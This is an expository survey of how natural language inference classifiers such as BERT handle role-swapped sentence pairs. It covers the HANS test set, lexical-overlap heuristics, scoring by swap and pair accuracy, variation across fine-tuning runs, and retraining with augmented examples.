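# Role reversal and entity swaps in natural language inference: do classifiers track who acts on whom?

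## What a role swap tests

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, assuming that another sentence, the premise, is true. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true, contradicts it if the hypothesis cannot be true, and is neutral towards it if the hypothesis could be true or false. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

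A role swap exchanges two participants in a relation and keeps every word. "The lawyer pushed the doctor" becomes "The doctor pushed the lawyer". The first sentence does not imply the second, since a different person did the pushing, but a classifier that uses only the words and ignores their order cannot tell them apart. This matters in practice because people use NLI models to check scientific text, where a claim may be entirely about which of two things acts on the other.

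### The task and its classifiers

Most of the classifiers tested this way were trained on two datasets. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford corpus, with 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers saw photo captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The dog sentences above come from the workers' instructions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which was built in much the same way. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides.

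The labels are human judgements, and annotators sometimes disagree. Bowman and colleagues asked four more people to label each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five annotators chose the same label for 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%.

A sentence-pair classifier reads the premise and hypothesis together and outputs one of the three labels. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became a common base for such classifiers. Google first trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by hiding some of the words and having the model guess them. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, describes how to turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples. The input is a single sequence made up of a special marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. Each token (a word or a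 piece of one) enters as the sum of three vectors, which encode the token itself, the sentence it belongs to and its position. Every layer updates each token's vector using all the others, and the final vector at the opening marker, called C, represents the whole pair.

Fine-tuning then adds a small matrix W with one row per label. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where CWᵀ gives one score per label and softmax rescales the scores so that all are positive and sum to one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through the procedure on SNLI, training the output layer from scratch and adjusting all the parameters taken from BERT. In 2018 the larger version of BERT correctly labelled 86.7% of the MNLI test pairs from genres that also appear in the training data.

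BERT receives word positions as part of its input, so a sentence and its role-swapped version give it different inputs. Whether its label comes to depend on that difference is determined by the training data, and MNLI has few examples that would teach it to. Williams and colleagues found that 1.2% of MNLI's hypotheses differ from their premises by the addition, substitution or shuffling of a single word. Workers who need a false sentence mostly write a new one. Reversed pairs are rare but do occur. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) report one that turns "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" into "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

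### Three edits with similar names

An argument role is the part a participant plays in a relation. In "The lawyer pushed the doctor", the lawyer is the agent, the one who acts, and the doctor is the patient, the one acted on. Other verbs have other roles. In "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle", Kendall is the agent, Peyton is the recipient, and the bicycle is the theme, the thing that changes hands. Roles depend on the event, not on position in the sentence, so the lawyer is still the agent in the passive "The doctor was pushed by the lawyer", even though the doctor comes first.

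"The lawyer pushed the doctor" has the form R(a,b), where R is the relation and a and b are its participants. A role swap turns it into R(b,a), "The doctor pushed the lawyer." Entity replacement changes one participant, giving R(a,c), "The lawyer pushed the banker." Word shuffling reorders the words at random, usually producing something like "doctor the pushed lawyer the". The five words have sixty distinct orders, since "the" occurs twice, and exactly one of them is the role swap.

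A classifier can detect an entity replacement because "banker" does not occur in the premise, without tracking who pushed whom. It can detect most shuffles because the hypothesis is ungrammatical. Of these edits, only the role swap preserves both the vocabulary and the grammar, so the classifier has to rely on the arrangement of the participants.

The literature uses these names loosely, so readers who rely on them can misread results. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker for machine-written summaries partly on examples made by "entity swap", which replaced a name in a sentence with a random one from the source document. "Charlton coach Guy Luzon", for example, became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". *CLIFF* (2021), also on summaries, uses the term for replacing a name with another of the same type,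 such as one place name with another. *PlainQAFact* (2025), on plain-language summaries of biomedical text, still uses "entity swap" for a test that substitutes other terms from a medical knowledge base.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, a dataset of near-identical sentence pairs, use "named entity swap" for the change from "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder" to "Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder", which is a role swap. The paper's full title also includes "word scrambling", though the method aims for fluent sentences and human raters corrected or discarded those that weren't. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, separate the two kinds of edit, with one dataset for changed names and another for switched roles.

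### When a swap changes the label

Whether the reversed sentence follows from the original depends on the relation. Some relations can never hold in both directions, some always do, and most may or may not.

| Relation | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric: cannot hold both ways | Anna is the parent of Ben. | Ben is the parent of Anna. | Contradiction |
| May or may not hold both ways | Anna helped Ben. | Ben helped Anna. | Neutral |
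| Symmetric: always holds both ways | Anna met Ben. | Ben met Anna. | Entailment |
| Converse verbs: the names trade places and the verb changes | Anna lent Ben a bicycle. | Ben borrowed a bicycle from Anna. | Entailment |
| Passive: the word order changes, the roles do not | Anna helped Ben. | Ben was helped by Anna. | Entailment |

The "lent" and passive rows reverse the order of the names but are not role swaps. They are included because a classifier that learned to reject every reversed order would get them wrong.

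*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language-understanding tests, includes hand-written pairs of most of these kinds. Swapping the two names in "John married Gary" gives a sentence that the original entails, but the same swap in "John likes Gary" does not. In its converse pair, which is about time, "Mary left before John entered" entails "John entered after Mary left". Shortened passives also test whether a classifier tracks roles. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". The two hypotheses differ only in the name, and both names occur in the premise, so the right answer depends on which name is the object of "saw".

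Real sentences fit the table less neatly. Tanchip, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring symmetry in natural language*, start from the logical definition that R is symmetric if R(x,y) holds exactly when R(y,x) does. They collected human ratings for 400 web sentences with 40 verbs, half of them traditionally symmetric. People compared each sentence with its reversed version on a scale from 1 (same meaning) to 5 (different meaning). "Meet" is on the symmetric list, but "This imagery will best meet your Web needs" averaged 4.0. "Hate" is on the asymmetric list, but a sentence that said Al-Anon can hate the alcoholic "and vice versa" averaged 1.4. Their "asymmetric" is looser than the table's, since it covers verbs like "love", where the reverse does not follow but may well be true. The verb alone therefore does not settle the label, and a test that relies on a list of verbs still needs someone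 to read the sentences.

The line between neutral and contradiction is even less clear, because it depends on whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Neither assuming the same event nor assuming different events works for every pair. If the event is always assumed to be the same, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about having had a sandwich for lunch. SNLI reduced the problem by tying both sentences to the same photo.

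The correct label for "The lawyer pushed the doctor" and its swap, "The doctor pushed the lawyer", depends on whether both sentences describe the same push. If they do, they contradict each other, and if there may have been two pushes, they are neutral. McCoy and colleagues met this problem when they built HANS, their test set for NLI classifiers, and merged neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment. That seems right for role swaps, because swapping the subject and object of an ordinary verb like "push" gives a sentence that is not entailed under either reading.

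Merging the labels does not fix a dataset that gives every swap the same label, though. Mitra and colleagues used VerbNet, a lexicon of English verbs and their roles, to find 646 verbs that accept the same kind of participant in two roles. They then swapped the participants in sentences with these verbs and labelled every resulting pair neutral. This is defensible for "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle". But the filter doesn't check whether the relation is symmetric, so it can let in a verb like "marry", for which the correct label is entailment. For an asymmetric relation, the correct label would be contradiction. The experiments also add these pairs to the training set of SNLI, whose annotators assumed that both sentences describe a single scene. On that assumption, even the bicycle pair looks more like a contradiction.

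Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words and phrases in real sentences, then had five raters judge whether each pair still meant the same. The raters accepted 5,725 of 47,290 pairs from Wikipedia as paraphrases, and 4,693 of 14,325 pairs from the question site Quora. A rule that labelled every pair "different meaning" would therefore have been wrong on 12% of the Wikipedia pairs and 33% of the Quora pairs. These figures cover swaps of adjectives and other words as well as names, so they are not an error rate for role swaps alone. "Different from" is a symmetric relation, and the raters split three to two on whether a question about why 20th-century music is "so different from" 21st-century music meant the same as its reversal.

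### Scoring a swap test

Swap accuracy is the share of role-swapped pairs that a classifier correctly labels as not entailed. It assumes that symmetric relations have been removed from the test. Interpreting it also requires pairs where entailment is the correct label, and the cleanest design gives every premise one entailed and one role-swapped hypothesis. For the premise "The lawyer pushed the doctor", the entailed hypothesis is "The doctor was pushed by the lawyer" and the role-swapped hypothesis is "The doctor pushed the lawyer".

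Pair accuracy is the share of these matched pairs for which the classifier gets both answers right. The idea comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which proposed testing models on small groups of similar examples and counting a group as correct only if every answer in it is correct.

Suppose there are 100 premises, and so 100 entailed pairs and 100 role-swapped pairs. A classifier that always answers "entailment" gets all the entailed pairs right and all the swapped ones wrong. That is 100 right answers out of 200, or 50% overall, with 0% swap accuracy and 0% pair accuracy. Other classifiers reach the same 50% in very different ways:

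| Classifier | Overall | Entailed pairs | Swap accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "neutral" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin between the two (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right on both halves of 50 items, wrong on both halves of the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The "neutral" row is a warning about swap accuracy on its own. A classifier can score 100% on it by never saying yes.

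*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out the range of pair accuracy that a given overall accuracy allows. If a classifier gets a of the 2n answers right on n matched items, the number of items with both halves right is at least max(0, a − n) and at most a/2, rounded down. The upper limit holds because each such item needs two right answers. The lower limit holds because the 2n − a mistakes can affect at most 2n − a items, which leaves at least n − (2n − a) = a − n items with both halves right. With 100 right answers out of 200, between 0 and 50 items can have both halves right, which are the two extremes in the table. With 150 right answers, the range is 50 to 75.

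Pair accuracy therefore tends to rise with overall accuracy, even if a model gets no better at telling the two halves apart. Johnson and Marasović correct for this by calculating how often the same number of right answers, distributed at random, would produce no more complete items than the model did. In their example, one model has 130 right answers and 45 complete items, and another has 150 and 55. The second model has more of both but scores 37.1% on the corrected measure, compared with 93.0% for the first. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally hard, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Role swaps, for instance, were much harder than passives for 2019 classifiers.

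Overall accuracy hides even more in an ordinary test set than it does here, because swaps make up so little of the set. If they are 1% of the pairs, a classifier that fails all of them loses only one percentage point. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested scored about 84% on MNLI and 0% on HANS's subject-object swaps. A test of role swaps therefore has to report swap accuracy separately, next to accuracy on entailed pairs.

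## The subject-object swap in the HANS test set

McCoy and colleagues released the HANS test set in 2019. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, and 1,000 of them swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". In 2018, three groups had run narrower tests on classifiers older than BERT, and all three found that the classifiers accepted most of the reversed sentences as entailed.

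### Swap tests before HANS

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) tested entity swaps in comparative sentences in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. Given "The woman is more cheerful than the man", a classifier had to accept an identical sentence as entailed and reject "The man is more cheerful than the woman". InferSent, a recurrent network with 84.8% accuracy on SNLI, scored 50.4% on this test because it labelled most pairs of both kinds as entailment.

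Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, swapped the subject and object of 971 premises from SNLI. Seven classifiers with 85% to 88% accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs answered "entailment" for between 84.9% and 99.7% of the swaps. People chose entailment for 2% of a sample of 100 swaps.

Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, rewrote SNLI hypotheses in the passive and then swapped the participants, so that "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three classifiers trained on SNLI got 1%, 1% and 5% of these right.

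### Three nested rules

McCoy and colleagues guessed that classifiers fail in this way because crowdsourced training data might reward a few simple rules that usually give the right label, and they proposed three candidates. A classifier that learned such rules would look competent until it was tested on sentence pairs where the rules give the wrong label.

Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram of how its words group together, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

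These rules are nested because a complete clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always uses only the premise's words. The overlap rule therefore covers every case that the other two cover. The role swap falls under the overlap rule alone, since "The lawyer saw the doctor" uses only words from "The doctor saw the lawyer" but is not an unbroken run of them. To tell the rules apart, the test items for each rule exclude cases covered by a narrower one, so no overlap item has a hypothesis that is also a run or a clause of its premise.

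For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and a program generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The swap template is "The N1 V the N2" followed by "The N2 V the N1", where N1 and N2 are nouns and V is a verb.

McCoy and colleagues drew on a core vocabulary in which any noun makes a sensible subject or object for any of the verbs. Otherwise, a template could produce "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", and a classifier could reject the second sentence without looking at the premise, because books do not read.

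Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI plus their passive examples, showing it only the hypotheses. It labelled 96% of the reversed passives, such as the umbrella sentences, correctly because the hypotheses were absurd. When they reversed the names of people instead, as in "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name", a hypothesis-only classifier scored 16%. The full classifiers scored 4%, 3% and 0% on the reversed names before any retraining on such examples.

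Some HANS items depend on knowing that a verb like "believed" can take a whole clause as its object. As a second control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every construction the item needs, so that a classifier would at least have seen the usage.

### Is the merged label fair?

HANS merges neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, but a classifier trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels. McCoy and colleagues took the classifier's highest-scoring label, then converted neutral or contradiction to non-entailment. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) instead adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities.

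Choosing the most probable label can give a different result from adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities together. If a classifier gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the top label is entailment, but the combined probability of non-entailment is 60%. The two methods always agree when one label has more than half of the probability, and McCoy and colleagues found that one label nearly always did. They also merged neutral and contradiction in MNLI before training, and the classifiers still labeled almost everything in HANS as entailment.

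If anything, merging neutral and contradiction favours the classifiers, since one that picked among its three labels at random would reject two thirds of the swaps. Merging also fits how people judge these pairs. The annotators in Nie and colleagues' sample called 84% of the swaps contradictions and 14% neutral, so they split over the exact label but rarely chose entailment. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) still merges the labels in the same way.

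### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI, chosen because they handle a sentence in different ways:

- **DA** (Decomposable Attention) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no access to their order, so it has to fail on swaps.
- **ESIM** processes each sentence word by word with a recurrent network.
- **SPINN** combines words into phrases by following a parse tree.
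- **BERT** is the pretrained model described earlier, in its smaller "base" version.

The four classifiers' accuracies on the MNLI test set were 72%, 77%, 67% and 84% respectively. The table gives the share of pairs each classifier labelled correctly for five of the ten overlap templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
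| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | Non-entailment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. | The secretaries saw the actors. | Entailment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

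The first row gives swap accuracy, which is zero for three classifiers and 3% for SPINN. The plain swap changes both the roles and the order of the names. The non-entailed passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", change only the roles. A classifier that had only learned to reject reversed names would get the swaps right and the passives wrong. BERT got both the swaps and the non-entailed passives wrong and accepted every entailed passive, as a classifier that always answers "entailment" would.

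BERT did better on conjunctions, where it rejected 39% of the false hypotheses. But it also rejected 23% of the true ones, so part of that 39% comes from a general tendency to reject sentences of this kind rather than from tracking who saw whom.

Across the whole test set, every classifier scored between 93% and 100% for each of the three rules on pairs where the rule gives the right answer, and between 1% and 16% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. BERT's six scores average 55%, close to the 50% a classifier would score by always answering "entailment".

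These results have held up for BERT. Min and colleagues trained it on MNLI ten times, and it averaged 52% accuracy on HANS, answering "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Since half the pairs are entailed, these figures imply that BERT accepted about 97% of the true hypotheses and 93% of the false ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found that BERT rejected an average of 9.5% of the false overlap hypotheses over three training runs, though the runs differed widely. Large language models do better even without fine-tuning. In Min and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 82% on HANS overall.

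### Is HANS too hard, or too artificial?

McCoy and colleagues also gave HANS to people, to check whether models were failing because the test itself was bad. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each of them 57 HANS pairs mixed with ten very easy control pairs. They excluded the 105 workers who got any control wrong. The other 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists who had never heard of the project averaged 97%.

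HANS is harder for people than MNLI, on which earlier research put crowdworkers' accuracy at 92%. Some of the difficulty comes from sentences that mislead human readers as well as models. In an older psychology experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. Several of the subsequence templates in HANS resemble that sentence.

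But the workers made errors on both kinds of pairs, getting 75% of the entailed ones and 77% of the non-entailed ones right, whereas BERT's errors fell almost entirely on the non-entailed pairs. People who find a sentence confusing make mistakes in both directions, while a classifier that follows the overlap rule wrongly labels pairs as entailed. The human averages also cover all thirty templates, including the confusing ones. The plain swap seems easy for people, since Nie and colleagues' annotators accepted only 2% of their swaps, which came from real captions.

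The complaint that templates are artificial applies to HANS, whose sentences are short and formulaic. The thousand items from one template repeat a single construction with different words, so a score of 0.00 on the swap template is strong evidence about one sentence pattern but weak evidence about the variety of reversals in real text. The 2018 tests fill some of that gap. Nie and colleagues swapped participants in captions that people had written, Kim and colleagues did the same with hypotheses that people had written, and their classifiers failed about as badly. But real sentences often become absurd when reversed, while template sentences stay plausible but all look alike.

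A subtler version of the complaint is that HANS looks nothing like the training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) uses this point to explain its own low scores. It describes training sentences of 20 or 30 tokens that often share only one or two with their partner, while HANS sentences are shorter and match in all but one or two tokens. This description is fair, and it means that a classifier has few chances in training to learn how to handle such pairs. But unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the classifiers do well on the entailed half of HANS, which is just as unfamiliar.

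### How MNLI teaches the overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs that each rule applies to and counted how often the rule gave the right label. Because the rules nest, the overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
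| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A classifier can get these right by learning that a missing "not" signals contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. Only some of the remaining 128 pairs are reversals.

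Training on MNLI does little to push a classifier beyond the overlap rule, because training reduces total error and the rule causes very little of it. A classifier that always followed the rule would mislabel less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs as a result.

SNLI has a related bias. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by the share of words the two sentences have in common. Contradictions make up a third of the dataset but only 8.5% of the 1,000 most similar pairs, while 50.8% of those pairs are entailments and 40.7% are neutral. This explains well why a classifier fails to call a swapped comparative a contradiction. It explains less well why the classifier prefers "entailment" to "neutral", although a pair can rank high here without every word of the hypothesis appearing in the premise.

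McCoy and colleagues attribute the classifiers' failures mostly to the training data. Other research had shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a dataset as small as MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. On this account, BERT had the information about roles, but training on MNLI did not teach it to use that information for inference. McCoy and colleagues also think architecture matters, because SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent templates after training on the same pairs. Its use of parse trees seems to have let it pick up a signal that the others missed.

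RoBERTa is a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and much more pretraining. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned it on MNLI, it rejected 80.5% of the false overlap hypotheses, compared with BERT's 9.5%. The fine-tuning data were the same, so MNLI's shortage of counterexamples cannot be the whole explanation. It looks as if a model that starts with better representations can do well despite that shortage, though even RoBERTa rejected only 30% of the false subsequence hypotheses and 41% of the false constituent ones.

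It is also debatable whether a model should be blamed for failing to learn something its training data never taught. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it demands. The paper counts a training set as fair if a simple learner can master the task from it. This learner builds up the meaning of a sentence piece by piece and memorises the result of every operation it sees. In effect, the training data must show every operation applied to every kind of input that appears in the test.

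Nobody has shown that MNLI meets this standard for role swaps, and with so few counterexamples it would be surprising if it did. This is a good objection to the claim that BERT cannot learn to track roles, but not to the claim that BERT trained on MNLI fails to track them, which is what matters to someone about to use such a classifier. Fair data don't guarantee success either. Geiger and colleagues built artificial datasets to meet their standard, testing quantifiers and negation, and the standard networks still failed on them.

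### Retraining on HANS-like examples

If missing data caused the failure, adding the data should fix it. McCoy and colleagues used the same thirty templates to generate 30,000 pairs that do not appear in HANS. They added these pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained all four classifiers.

BERT and ESIM now scored at least 99% for every rule and both labels, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA, which does not use word order, reached only 26% on the false overlap hypotheses. The additions did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs for BERT (84.4%, up from 84.1%) or ESIM, but DA fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

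The 2018 studies had found much the same. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI plus 40,000 comparative pairs, it became almost perfect on comparatives without getting worse on SNLI. Kim and colleagues' retraining raised ESIM's accuracy on reversed passives from 1% to 98%. These results show that such networks can represent the difference, but not whether the classifiers learned about roles or about the templates.

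Nie and colleagues had already added swapped captions to ESIM's training data, which raised its rate of correct "contradiction" answers on new swaps from 2.1% to 99.1%. They then tested it on pairs in which the premise attaches an adjective to one noun and the hypothesis attaches it to another. People mostly label these pairs neutral. The retrained ESIM labeled 6.5% of them neutral, barely up from 4.8% before retraining, and 26.9% contradictions, up from 9.6%. It had learned something about swaps but very little about which adjective goes with which noun.

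To test for transfer, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the thirty templates from the added data in each of five experiments, trained the classifiers on the rest, and tested them on the withheld six. The table shows four of the withheld templates.

| Withheld template | Correct label | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
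| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", then "The judges saw the athlete" | Entailment | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Passive with roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Passive with roles kept | Entailment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, three classifiers rejected every plain swap, although the added data contained none. In the second row, from the same experiment, the hypothesis is true even though "judges" and "athlete" appear in the opposite order. BERT accepted 98% of these pairs before retraining and 20% afterwards. One explanation for both results is that the classifiers learned to treat reversed noun order as a sign that the hypothesis is false, perhaps with an exception for passives, which were still in the training data with both labels. That rule would classify every swap correctly without using information about who did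 what.

The classifiers failed most clearly on passives. When the experiment withheld passives with reversed roles, the added data contained a thousand passives with the roles kept, all labelled entailment, and the classifiers got every reversed one wrong. When it withheld passives with the roles kept, the added data contained a thousand reversed ones, all labelled non-entailment, and the classifiers got every one with the roles kept wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in this second case BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. The added passives fit both that rule and the correct one, and the classifiers learned the rule based on sentence form.

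When the added data contained no such trap, BERT generalized to some extent. It reached 84% on withheld pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", up from 8%. It also improved on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparatives, which share neither vocabulary nor construction with HANS. It rejected 73% of the false hypotheses on short comparatives, up from 28%, but only 33% on long ones, up from 26%. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to most HANS sentences being short. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) treats it as overfitting to the surface form of the templates, and tries to avoid it by building the added examples from more varied sentences in an existing corpus.

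## Variation between training runs and repair with swapped examples

BERT may fail on role swaps because it does not represent who did what to whom, or it may represent this but not use it, because using it almost never helps on MNLI. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the training data and measuring swap accuracy again. This comparison needs a stable baseline, but BERT's swap accuracy can vary widely between runs of the same training recipe.

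### One hundred runs of the same recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same training pairs three times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs.

The runs behaved very similarly on MNLI's own development set of 9,815 held-out pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. One of the 526, whose correct label is contradiction, resembles a role swap. In the premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows a horse called Gray Cloud, and in the hypothesis the two horses are swapped.

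The same classifiers differed widely on the HANS hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but do not follow from it. The table gives the share of each template's pairs that they correctly rejected.

| Premise | False hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
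| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

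One classifier rejected two thirds of the role swaps and another rejected none, and a user could not have told them apart by their MNLI scores. Passives are the exception to this variation, because every run failed them. The original HANS paper reported a score of 0.00 for BERT on role swaps, which is a possible result for this recipe but at the very bottom of the range.

### What a single run can show

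Suppose two training methods are equally good, and a researcher trains one classifier with each. If swap accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, the difference between the two classifiers has a standard deviation of about 0.17 × √2, or 0.24. A 20-point improvement reported from one run of each method may therefore be due to chance. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation slowly, because the standard error of a mean over n runs is 0.17/√n, which is about 0.08 for five runs and 0.05 for twelve. These figures are rough, since scores cannot fall below zero and the distribution is skewed.

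Picking the best run by its MNLI score doesn't help either, because those scores hardly differ. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one. They recommend evaluating several runs of any model.

Later work supports this picture for BERT. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) tested models at points along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned classifiers. If the error stays low along the whole line, the two classifiers are in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. BERT classifiers fell into clusters that matched how well they generalized. As *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarizes it, the runs that used syntax and the runs that treated sentences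 as bags of words were in separate basins. RoBERTa did much better on the overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) attributes some of BERT's instability to optimization trouble, where gradients shrink towards zero on their way through the network. The remaining variation is between runs that reach the same training loss but perform differently on test data. The variation on HANS looks like this second kind.

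All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would make results even less consistent. Results from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds, support this. Two classifiers agreed on 88.3% of the false HANS pairs when they were built on the same pretrained model, but on only 81.9% when they were built on different ones. Larger models also vary between runs. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the accuracy of fine-tuned large language models on RTE, a small entailment dataset, had a standard deviation of about four percentage points over five seeds (a variance of 18.2).

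Training settings that papers tend to mention only in an appendix may matter as much as the seed. Ordinary BERT classifiers trained on MNLI averaged about 15% on all 15,000 false HANS pairs in the 100 runs, about 5% in Ravuru and Srivastava's three runs, and 32% in five runs in Delbari and Pilehvar's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Both later studies made five passes through the data, but Delbari and Pilehvar used batches of 32 pairs and so updated the model about 61,000 times. Ravuru and Srivastava used batches of 1,024, which allows at most about 1,900 updates. This difference may explain much of the gap. Min and colleagues (2025) kept to the customary three passes but noted that training for more than ten significantly improves HANS scores. Part of BERT's reported failure may therefore result from the convention of stopping after three passes.

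### Two explanations and what they predict

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, a 2020 paper by Min, McCoy and three others, set out the two explanations as rival hypotheses. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretrained BERT lacks some of the syntactic information the task needs. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts the information but has seen too few MNLI examples to learn that this information matters for inference.

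The two hypotheses predict different results from adding a small amount of training data. If BERT already has the word-order information and only needs to learn to use it, a few hundred examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If the information is missing, BERT has to learn each construction from scratch, so it should need many examples and show little transfer. It is also possible that one hypothesis is true for some constructions and the other for the rest.

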